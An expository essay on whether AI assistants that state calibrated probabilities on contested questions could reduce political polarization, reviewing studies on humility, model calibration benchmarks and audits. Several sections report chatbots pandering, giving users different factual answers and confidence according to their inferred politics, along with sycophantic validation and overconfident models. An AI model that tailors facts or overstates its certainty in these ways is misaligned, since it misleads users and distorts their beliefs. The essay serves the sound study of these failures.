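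In three of the four comparisons, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered average trust in the headline, although the change wasn't always statistically significant. People may take an AI's failure to confirm a claim as a sign that the claim is false. An assistant that declines to judge a contested question could therefore push its users toward disbelief. By giving a probability, it could at least show which way the evidence leans.

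### When lower trust is the right response

Participants also followed the fact-checking bots when the bots were wrong. When a bot called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called one true. They would have been better off trusting the bots somewhat less, or knowing better which verdicts to doubt.

A lower trust rating after an AI admits uncertainty isn't necessarily a failure. Van der Bles and colleagues make this point about official statistics. Readers who had not realized that an unemployment figure was uncertain can reasonably trust it less once they find out.

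How much less a user should trust an assistant that admits uncertainty depends on how accurate the assistant is compared with the user. If a user's estimates are typically off by 20 points, the user thinks the assistant's are typically off by 10, and their errors are independent, the user should give the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.8. If the assistant then admits that its estimates are also typically off by 20, the best weight drops to 0.5. A user who lowers the weight to 0.5 will typically be off by about 14 points, compared with 16 for a user who keeps it at 0.8.

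Expressing too much doubt has the opposite effect. If the assistant's typical error is 10 points but its hedging makes it sound like 20, the weight the user gives its answer still falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the user's typical error rises from about 9 points to 11. Whether this loss of trust helps or harms the user therefore depends on how well the doubt the assistant expresses matches its actual error.

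The level of trust in an assistant that makes people's estimates most accurate may not be the level that brings opposed groups closest together. If two groups start 70 points apart and both give the assistant a weight of 0.8, they end up 14 points apart, compared with 35 at a weight of 0.5. An assistant that hid its uncertainty could bring the groups much closer together while making both estimates less accurate.

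## Does making people less certain of their own views reduce polarization?

An assistant that answers "70%" gives people a number to move toward, and it might also set an example. Someone who often hears an AI say how sure it is, and why it might be wrong, could start treating their own opinions the same way. If supporters and opponents of the minimum wage both became humbler about what they know, they might moderate their views, even on questions they had never asked the assistant about, or dislike each other less.

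For an assistant's doubt to reduce polarization this way, it has to make listeners humbler about their views, and that humility has to make them less polarized. Researchers have mostly tested the second step, usually without an AI.

### How researchers measure humility

Most measures of intellectual humility are questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs may be wrong." In *Intellectual humility and between-party animus*, Bowes, Blanchard and colleagues (2020) gave three such questionnaires to 845 Americans in two samples. The shortest has six statements about how people view their own beliefs. Another has nine, which the researchers applied to political views. The longest has 22 and also covers how people treat those who disagree with them.

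Participants also rated how much anger, disgust and similar feelings they had toward someone from the opposing party, and how upset they would be if a close relative married one. Humbler people reported less dislike on both measures, but some parts of humility mattered more than others. These are the lowest and highest correlations across the two samples and the two measures of dislike:

| What the statements cover | Correlation with dislike of the other party |
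|---|---|
| Not feeling threatened by disagreement | −0.29 to −0.47 |
| Respect for other people's views | −0.25 to −0.44 |
| Lack of overconfidence | −0.27 to −0.42 |
| Willingness to revise one's views | −0.14 to −0.24 |
| Humility about politics in particular | −0.31 to −0.44 |

An assistant that states probabilities would probably most directly teach people to be willing to revise their views, and this willingness had the weakest association with dislike.

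Humility was much less related to positions on issues. In the second sample, Bowes and colleagues measured how consistently people sided with one party across 20 policy statements. Most humility scores were nearly unrelated to this. Only people who were humble about politics were less one-sided (−0.27), and people who felt less threatened by disagreement were slightly more one-sided (0.20). Scores on the political humility questionnaire also had a fairly strong negative correlation with certainty about politics, so Bowes and colleagues suspect that it may partly measure indifference.

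People can also describe themselves as humble without behaving that way. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) scored how humbly people acted in group discussions. The scores were almost unrelated to the same people's answers to the 22-statement questionnaire, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.05.

None of this shows that making people humbler would make them less polarized. Agreeable people might be both humbler and slower to dislike their opponents, though the link in Bowes's data remained after the researchers accounted for general personality traits. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bowes says future research should investigate whether humility reduces polarization. Testing that requires experiments that try to change how humble people are.

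### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how a toilet or a combination lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that the same illusion supports extreme political views.

In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a single-payer health care system and merit pay for teachers. They then explained in detail how two of the policies would work and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

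Their positions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, or about 9%. Because some of them might have toned down their second answer out of embarrassment at a poor explanation, the researchers had another group state their positions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, so embarrassment about changing a recorded answer can't fully account for the shift.

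In the second experiment, some participants explained how a policy would work, and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. For the minimum wage, explaining would mean tracing how higher pay affects prices, hiring and the use of machines, while listing reasons might produce only "workers deserve more." Explaining moderated people's positions, but listing reasons did not. However, the difference between the groups was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the analysis included only 112 people.

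In the third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group. People with the strongest views were less likely to donate if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

The moderating effect, which was appealing as an easy way to make people less extreme without telling them what to think, did not replicate in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021). Crawford and Ruscio registered their plans in advance, then repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again felt that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme, and they favored their own side as much as before.

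The result was even less encouraging in Walker, Zhang and Cheng's (2024) *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, where people who explained policies took more extreme positions. The study tested 5,139 people in Hong Kong in the aftermath of its political conflict. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a page in a database of replications, records that both of these attempts to repeat the original study failed.

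The task doesn't seem to reduce hostility much either. *I Know That I Know Nothing*, by Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, tested whether it would weaken people's prejudice toward groups with different views. The first experiment, with 296 people, didn't support the idea.

The replications are larger than the original experiments, so the original effect on people's positions was probably much smaller than it seemed, or absent, but the effect on their sense of understanding looks real. That effect may not require thinking about politics, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing can make people realize they understand unrelated things less well than they thought.

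People can realize that they know less than they thought and still keep the same position. This can be rational. Someone who opposes a flat tax because they think the rich should pay a higher rate has little reason to change their mind after failing to explain how the tax would work. Similarly, a user who learns from an AI that the evidence on the minimum wage is mixed could keep the same position on it.

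### Courses, messages and conversations

Longer programs have had better results, mostly in how people feel about the other side. *The Online Educational Program 'Perspectives' Improves Affective Polarization* (Welker, Duong and colleagues, 2023) tested a course of eight half-hour lessons on moral disagreement, mental biases and handling conflict. One technique used in the lessons is the illusion of explanatory depth.

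Two randomized trials tested the course, each with a control group that took it later. The first enrolled 341 government finance officers. Humility rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the course group and was still 0.36 above its starting level eight weeks after the course ended. It didn't change in the control group. Dislike of the other party also fell in the course group, but the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant.

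The second trial included 775 college students, assigned by class. Humility rose by only 0.17 standard deviations, but dislike fell by 0.67 on a measure of warmth and by 0.56 on a measure of how people described the two parties. Neither changed significantly in the control group. The researchers didn't follow the students after the course ended.

The trial with the larger rise in humility had the smaller and less certain drop in dislike, which is the opposite of what should happen if humility were what reduced dislike. Humility and dislike were also uncorrelated among the students at the start. The course teaches listening skills and corrects exaggerated beliefs about the other party, and either could have reduced dislike without making anyone humbler.

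Many participants also dropped out. Only 153 of the finance officers completed the second survey, and the students' warmth result is based on 105 people. Welker and Duong work for the organization that created the course, and Jonathan Haidt, another of the researchers, co-founded that organization. Neither trial measured issue polarization.

Shorter interventions also seem to affect feelings. Anson (2024), in *Partisan, Humble Thyself*, randomly showed some of 1,049 participants messages meant to reduce overconfidence about their political knowledge. The messages softened participants' judgments of the other party and made them more willing to talk to its supporters. These messages are closer to what an assistant might do, but they addressed participants' overconfidence, whereas an assistant that says "70%" describes only its own confidence.

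The relationship with the other person may matter too. In *Increases in intellectual humility* (Thorson, Beck and colleagues, 2025), 937 people had four guided conversations with a partner. Humility increased over time, especially among people who felt close to their partner, and the researchers measured it again a month after the last conversation. In a study by Hanel and colleagues, self-affirmation, or reflecting on values that matter to you, led people to behave more humbly in a later debate. Both methods may work by making it less threatening to be wrong. A chatbot might have an advantage because people don't have to lose face in front of another person, but they may also feel less close to it.

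### AI conversations that weaken beliefs

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and the economy. The researchers randomly instructed the model to strengthen each person's stated view, to weaken it, or to discuss a nonpolitical topic. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that the model could strengthen beliefs.

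Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment. It estimates that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation, based on 1,293 people who took part in both surveys.

One possible reason for the asymmetry is that people who already feel very sure have little room to become surer. They have probably also heard the arguments for their side, while some arguments against it may be new to them. But the asymmetry isn't universal. In the election experiments, people became more committed to their candidate after talking to a bot that agreed with them.

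Repeated conversations may weaken only some people's convictions. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 people each hold four conversations with one of four leading models, on topics such as climate change and misinformation, and report their conviction after each one. The researchers concluded, as the title indicates, that the models could persuade only psychologically susceptible people. An average loss of 4 points could likewise come from a large change in a few people.

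### Arguing against yourself

Another way to make people doubt their views is to have them argue for the other side. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 527 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against their own view on a topic such as voting by mail. Most did so with GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

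The chatbot always argued against the position the researchers had assigned. People who defended their own view therefore heard it argue for the other side, while people who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend what they believed.

Zhu and colleagues expected arguing against oneself to reduce dislike more. It reduced it less:

| | Movement toward the other side on the issue | Reduction in dislike |
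|---|---|---|
| Defending one's own view to the AI, compared with arguing against it to the AI | 0.20 more | 0.21 more |
| Defending one's own view to the AI, compared with defending it in an essay | 0.43 more | 0.33 more (p = 0.058) |

The differences are in standard deviations. Among people who argued against their own view, those who used the AI did no better on either outcome than those who wrote an essay. The AI may have undone some of the exercise's benefit by giving its users good arguments for what they already believed.

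Among people who argued against their own view, the friendlier version of the chatbot, which looked for common ground, reduced dislike more than the version that tried to win. The friendlier version made no detectable difference among people who defended their own view. This partly fits the earlier finding that a receptive bot improved feelings more than a blunt one.

Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session on a new topic. Among those who had defended their own view, dislike of people who disagreed with them had risen again. Because the questions now concerned disagreement about the new topic, the researchers couldn't tell whether the drop in dislike had lasted for the original one. After the first session, participants' views had softened on its topic, but their positions on three other issues had not changed.

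People who had argued against themselves reported being more inclined to consider other people's perspectives when they came back. The rise was small, the researchers hadn't planned to test for it, and only ten essay writers were available for comparison. It could mean that doubts people raise themselves take time to have an effect, or it could be chance.

The experiment also suggests that changing people's positions is not the main way to reduce their dislike of each other. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the shift in positions could account for about 15% of the extra reduction in dislike from defending one's own view. Argyle and colleagues similarly found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their democratic respect for opponents.

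### Does an AI's doubt rub off?

In all of these experiments, people lost confidence because someone challenged them, taught them or gave them a difficult task. Hearing an assistant say it is 70% confident is a milder intervention, and there is only limited evidence that it makes people less certain of their own views.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this idea, since some people in their experiment may have adopted the AI's doubt after reading hedged answers. In another experiment described earlier, people became less confident in their final answers when an AI marked its whole answer as uncertain. But both experiments measured confidence about the question the AI had just answered. A person who lowers their estimate from 90% to 80% because the AI said 70% has learned something about that claim, but may be just as sure of everything else as before.

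To detect humility, researchers would need to ask people about something the AI hadn't discussed. For example, two groups could use an assistant for several weeks, one receiving flat answers and the other calibrated probabilities. Researchers could then ask both groups how sure they are about a political claim that never came up. They could also include a task that compares people's confidence with their accuracy, because self-described humility is a poor guide to behavior.

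The effect may be small. Users who hear "I'm not sure" sometimes conclude that the AI has limited knowledge, which gives them no reason to question their own. They might also feel superior to an assistant that keeps admitting doubt. Saying "The studies disagree, so nobody can be very sure" seems more likely to make users think again, because it applies to them too. People trust humble scientists more than arrogant ones, but that trust doesn't necessarily make them humbler themselves.

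### Less sure, but how much closer?

Suppose an assistant does make both sides less certain. Whether this narrows the gap depends on what people become less certain about.

In the minimum-wage example, opponents start out 90% sure that the increase would cost jobs, and supporters are 80% sure that it wouldn't. If each side loses 4 points of confidence in its own answer, opponents put the chance of job losses at 86% and supporters put it at 24%, so the gap falls from 70 points to 62.

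But many surveys ask separately what people think and how sure they are. An opponent of the increase could go from "strongly oppose, very sure" to "strongly oppose, fairly sure," and a supporter from "strongly support, very sure" to "strongly support, fairly sure." Both would be less certain, but their positions would be as far apart as before. Similarly, Crawford and Ruscio found that people felt they understood policies less but kept their positions.

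Lower certainty could still reduce polarization later by making people more responsive to new evidence. In the model where people weigh advice by its precision, someone who gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.2 would raise that weight to one-third if the variance of their own belief doubled. If the AI then said 70%, the gap between the two sides would shrink from 70 points to about 47, compared with 56 at the original weight.

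Being less certain makes people give more weight to what they hear, so it can also drive them apart, depending on which sources they hear. If opponents next hear a source on their own side say that job losses are certain, and supporters hear one on theirs say that job losses are impossible, the gap grows to 76 points when people give the source a weight of 0.2 and to 80 when they give it a weight of one-third.

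### The cost to people who were right

Making people less confident helps them if they were overconfident. Suppose 100 people answer a factual question, each 90% sure of their answer. A standard way to score their beliefs is to square the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

| People who are right | Average score at 90% confidence | Average score at 86% confidence |
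|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

If only 60 people are right, losing 4 points of confidence makes the group more accurate on average, though it makes those 60 slightly less accurate. If 90 are right, the group's confidence already matches how often its members are right, so the added doubt makes the group less accurate.

Studies that challenge only mistaken beliefs can't detect this drawback, because in them any added doubt is an improvement. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, for instance, describes research on whether conversations with ChatGPT can reduce Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in false beliefs. In the GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, the researchers told the model to weaken whatever view a person had stated. Many of those views were about policy, where there may be no correct answer to compare them with.

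A calibrated assistant should not try to make everyone less certain, because strong evidence should make some users more certain. Users would then see its confidence rise as well as fall with the evidence, which may be more useful to learn than doubt alone.

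## Are the confidence statements of current AI models accurate, and the same for everyone?

A stated probability can help opposed groups agree on the truth only if it is accurate and the same for both groups. On questions with known answers, the confidence that some 2026 models state is fairly accurate, while for others it is much too high. Researchers know far less about the confidence models state on contested questions.

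### Where a confidence statement comes from

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to combine the probabilities it assigned to the answer's *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%.

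Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers say that a $17 minimum wage would cost jobs, the confidence score for that claim is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is and use the number or phrase it writes.

These methods can give very different results for the same claim. Suppose a model always answers that the increase would reduce employment, and has five equally likely ways of wording it. Its answers agree 100% of the time, but the token probabilities are lower because they are split among the wordings. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in all 20 answers.

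A stated number has a different weakness, which is that the model generates it like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. That could explain why so many models overstate their confidence, but it can't be the full explanation, because some models' stated numbers do track their accuracy.

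Companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*), so tests of commercial models often rely on the confidence numbers in the models' answers.

### Scoring confidence

Researchers call the squared-difference score from the earlier example of 100 people the *Brier score*, and they use it for models too. Lower scores are better. For example:

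| Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| 70% | Right | 0.09 |
| 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

The average is 0.125. If the model had said 95% every time, its score would have been about 0.23. Exaggerating worsens the score on average, because a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by saying 70%.

The Brier score also depends on how many answers are correct, so a poor score doesn't always mean poor calibration. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time gets a worse score, 0.21, even though it is perfectly calibrated and right far more often. To measure calibration separately from accuracy, researchers also report the *calibration gap*, which is average stated confidence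 minus the share of correct answers. In the table above, both are 75%, so the gap is zero.

### How recent models score

ConfidenceBench (July 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

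Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A perfectly calibrated model never does worse than 0.25 on average, so Flash-Lite's score must be at least partly due to overconfidence, not just lack of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

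Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a task closer to real research. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one version they had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to search a full set. These are the results for two of the models, counting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%:

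| Model and documents | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full set | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full set | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%, so its ratings did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5's highest confidence ratings were much closer to its actual accuracy. But when it stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, it was right only about 65% of the time.

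With only 41 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the models are probably somewhat less overconfident than the results suggest. Sánchez still found many confident errors under every scoring method. The six models also tended to miss the same questions, so a user who checks one assistant's answer with another does not get a fully independent second opinion.

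### Turning numbers into words

Even if a model has a good estimate, it may choose the wrong words for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods or cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

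GPT-5.4 described likelihood very well. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger words went with higher probabilities, and its words were off from the meanings experts assign them by an average of only 8 points. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

No model scored above 0.40 for describing certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" for almost everything, even when the prompt stated how concentrated the estimates were. An assistant that does this might describe a 70% estimate based on 88 studies the same way as one based on two.

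The test may exaggerate the problem, though. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, and the most certain ones less than 2, so calling all of them "somewhat certain" isn't unreasonable. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance of the forecasts.

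Yeh and colleagues try to correct the wording itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's confidence, for example by how often 20 answers agree.
2. Correct that number using questions with known answers. If the model is right only 75% of the time when its answers agree 90% of the time, 90% becomes 75%.
3. Look up hedges that readers associate with the corrected number.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

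With agreement between answers as the measure, this correction reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average across five models and three sets of questions. The reduction was still 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different set of questions. Most of this work used language models in place of human readers, although Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ones. Generating 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation.

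### When there is no answer key

To correct a model's confidence about minimum wages in this way, researchers would need to know which claims in a large set of contested claims are true. They usually don't know, so they have to test the model on something else.

Researchers could test a model's confidence on forecasts whose outcomes will become known. For example, the answer to "Will restaurant employment in California be higher a year from now?" can't have been in the model's training data. With 100 independent forecasts that the model rated at 70%, researchers could estimate how often such forecasts come true to within about 9 percentage points. But restaurant employment can rise even if a minimum wage increase holds it back. The contested claim is about what would have happened without the increase, which nobody can observe. Good forecasts would show that the model can predict the economy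 and estimate its own uncertainty, but not that it is right about the effect of the minimum wage.

Mathematics offers a rare test of a model's stated confidence on open questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of success on each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model try the other 87. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the model had given the success a higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

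The model's estimates therefore contained information about problems that nobody had solved. But this measure depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate had been 10 points too high. Economists also have no way to settle the minimum-wage debate that is comparable to checking a mathematical proof.

Later replications can test a model's confidence on claims closer to the contested ones. In 2013, a model could have estimated the chance that explaining a policy makes people more moderate, and the failed replications of 2021 would have counted against a high estimate. The test works only if the model hasn't been exposed to the replications. Researchers also don't choose which studies to repeat at random, and a replication may not settle what a result means. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reached a different conclusion from the original analysis of 138 minimum-wage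 increases because they measured employment differently. A model could correctly predict that the original numbers would replicate and still be unable to determine which measure is better.

Surveys of experts are available for many contested questions, but the share of experts who think something is likely can differ from the average probability they give it. If 60 of 100 economists put the chance of job losses at 90% and the other 40 put it at 40%, 60% think losses are likely, but their average estimate is 70%. Researchers can use a survey that collects probabilities to check whether an assistant represents expert opinion fairly, but not whether the experts are right. Agreement between the experts and the model isn't independent confirmation either, because the model has learned from what they wrote. Users who think economists are biased will also have little reason to accept expert opinion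 as the standard.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If a model gives a 70% chance that the increase would eliminate jobs and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it wouldn't, at least one number is wrong. At least one is also wrong if the model gives two people different probabilities for the same claim and neither has given it new evidence.

### Different answers for different users

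*AI Pandering*, a March 2026 audit by James Bisbee and colleagues, tested for this kind of inconsistency. The researchers had a DeepSeek model play five types of user, from the far left to the far right, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. They never stated their ideology, but their arguments made it fairly clear. Every user asked the same factual questions at the end of the conversation.

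One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered "no" outright more than 85% of the time for centrists and liberals, but only 60% to 70% of the time for far-right users. Otherwise it tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" first, or to say there was no credible evidence of "widespread" fraud. The difference was smaller for Grok, which answered "no" outright about 75% of the time for liberals and 65% for far-right users.

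The chatbots also gave different types of users different numerical confidence that the 2020 election had been secure. Grok's average was roughly 80% or higher for every type of user, so the largest difference was probably no more than about 20 points. On the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots gave almost the same written answers to everyone. Many contested questions leave room for hedging, and Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt more to the user on such questions.

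The audit also reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This is weaker evidence that the chatbots contradict themselves than the results on factual questions. The simulated users argued for whole sets of opinions, including some that people on either side might accept, such as that individuals have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with much of what both sides said without changing its view of any fact. The simulated users also expressed their politics more clearly than most real people do, so the researchers describe their estimates as upper bounds.

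The minimum-wage example shows how tailoring estimates to the listener can cancel the benefit of stating a probability. If the assistant gives both sides its honest estimate of 70%, and both have a trust weight of 0.3, the gap between them narrows from 70 points to 49. But if it tells opponents 90% and supporters 20%, it only repeats what each group already believes, and the gap stays at 70.

A smaller tilt does less damage. With answers of 80% and 60%, the gap would fall to 55 points, as in the earlier example, so the tilt cancels less than a third of the narrowing. But if the two groups had started at 60% and 40%, the same 20-point difference would cancel all of it. Tilts of this size therefore matter most when people disagree mildly.

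Models may tailor their answers to an imagined user even when they know nothing about the real one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that, when a question came without any information about the person asking, models said 75% of the time that this person would prefer an answer typical of Democrats. In a follow-up, six models answered 30 highly partisan survey questions from a user described as an "ordinary American", a student or a retiree. Answers differed little among these three descriptions, and much less than when the prompt hinted at the user's party. An audit that treats a model's answer to an anonymous user as the model's honest estimate could therefore be relying on an answer that is already tailored.

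### What agreeable chatbots do to opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such chatbots affect users. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked about topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions.

A chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and made people 4 points more certain, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). A chatbot that challenged their views made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. If both sides of a debate moved outward by 2.7 points, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

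People became more extreme because the validating chatbot gave them one-sided facts. Its validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but apparently not more polarizing. This suggests that giving everyone the same confidence level may not be enough to reduce polarization, since an assistant could tell both sides it is 70% confident in a claim and still give each side only the reasons that side likes.

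Users may not notice the problem. In these experiments they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If a tilt makes people trust the assistant more, it could even bring the two sides closer together than an honest answer would. Suppose opponents hear 80% and supporters hear 60%, and the tilt raises both trust weights from 0.3 to 0.5. The gap would fall to 45 points, compared with 49 if both groups heard an honest 70% and the weights stayed at 0.3. But the assistant would have misled both groups about its estimate.

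Sycophancy can also make people surer of themselves outside politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people. Talking to a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were in the right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Sycophantic feedback made them more confident but less likely to find it.

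Conlon and Schwardmann found a milder effect. Extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence between opposing users but did not clearly make their views diverge. Sycophancy seems most harmful when the chatbot strongly favors the user's side, which ordinary assistants may not often do.

Standard tests of calibration could miss sycophancy entirely. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers. On a general knowledge exam afterward, its average calibration error had risen by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.

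A model can also be calibrated on average while expressing more confidence in claims to users who already believe them. Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true, and a model states 80% confidence in each claim to users who believe it and 60% to users who don't. If the two groups are the same size, its average confidence is 70%, so its calibration gap is zero. Researchers have to compare answers across users to detect the difference.

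### Demanding a straight answer

How people phrase a question matters too. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school student reports an experiment with 900 responses from three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 50 objective questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether remote work is better than office work. The prompt either invited caveats, added nothing, or demanded an answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini then rated how much each response hedged, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (avoids commitment):

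| Prompt | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Adds nothing | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The demand removed most of the hedging on subjective questions, even though it gave the models no new information. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

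The experiment measured style, not accuracy. Larger models may also be less affected by the pressure. A human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 67% of a sample of responses and was within one point on 92%. Most of the subjective questions concerned values or preferences, where there may be no probability to state. But the pressure might also affect accuracy. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models judged their own knowledge less accurately when prompts told them to be decisive.

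If people who are already sure of their views ask more bluntly, they may get unhedged answers while less certain people get hedged ones. None of the prompts asked for a probability, so the experiment can't show whether a model would still give one when asked bluntly. It might, because "about 70%" is already a direct answer.

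## What should a model specification say about disputed factual questions?

An assistant's training partly determines whether it answers a question about the minimum wage with "about 80%", with "probably" or with a paragraph for each side. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long statements of how they want their models to behave, and both want them to express uncertainty honestly and treat people on opposing political sides fairly. But neither company tells its models to volunteer a percentage on a disputed question, and OpenAI's default is to avoid giving one.

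### OpenAI's rules

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant was supposed to "inform, not influence". If the facts contradicted a user, it should still present them, but acknowledge that the user could believe whatever they wanted.

This rule is hard to follow literally because accurate information often changes people's minds, as OpenAI acknowledged in the same passage. In February 2025 OpenAI reorganized the rules under the heading "Seek the truth together", and the aim became to avoid "steering users with an agenda", according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. By the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the default had become "Don't have an agenda". Under that default, the assistant must never steer users toward goals of its own, whether by manipulating them, selectively emphasizing some viewpoints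 or refusing to discuss a controversial topic.

Under the 2024 wording, an honest estimate of 80% that moved a supporter of the minimum wage from 20% to 38% could look like a failure. The newer wording allows it, as long as the assistant wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. The assistant should still avoid "attempting to influence or constrain" users' conclusions. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user unless asked. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", OpenAI wants the assistant to make the case for taxes.

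OpenAI tells the assistant to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support when a question is factual, and to describe the competing views without taking a side when it is moral, in most cases. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence, which is a sensible guard against false balance. But OpenAI's example of a good answer doesn't show how to do this. When a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the example assistant replies that higher taxes can bring in significant revenue and that, according to opponents, they could discourage investment. Both are empirical claims, but the reader doesn't learn how likely or large either effect is.

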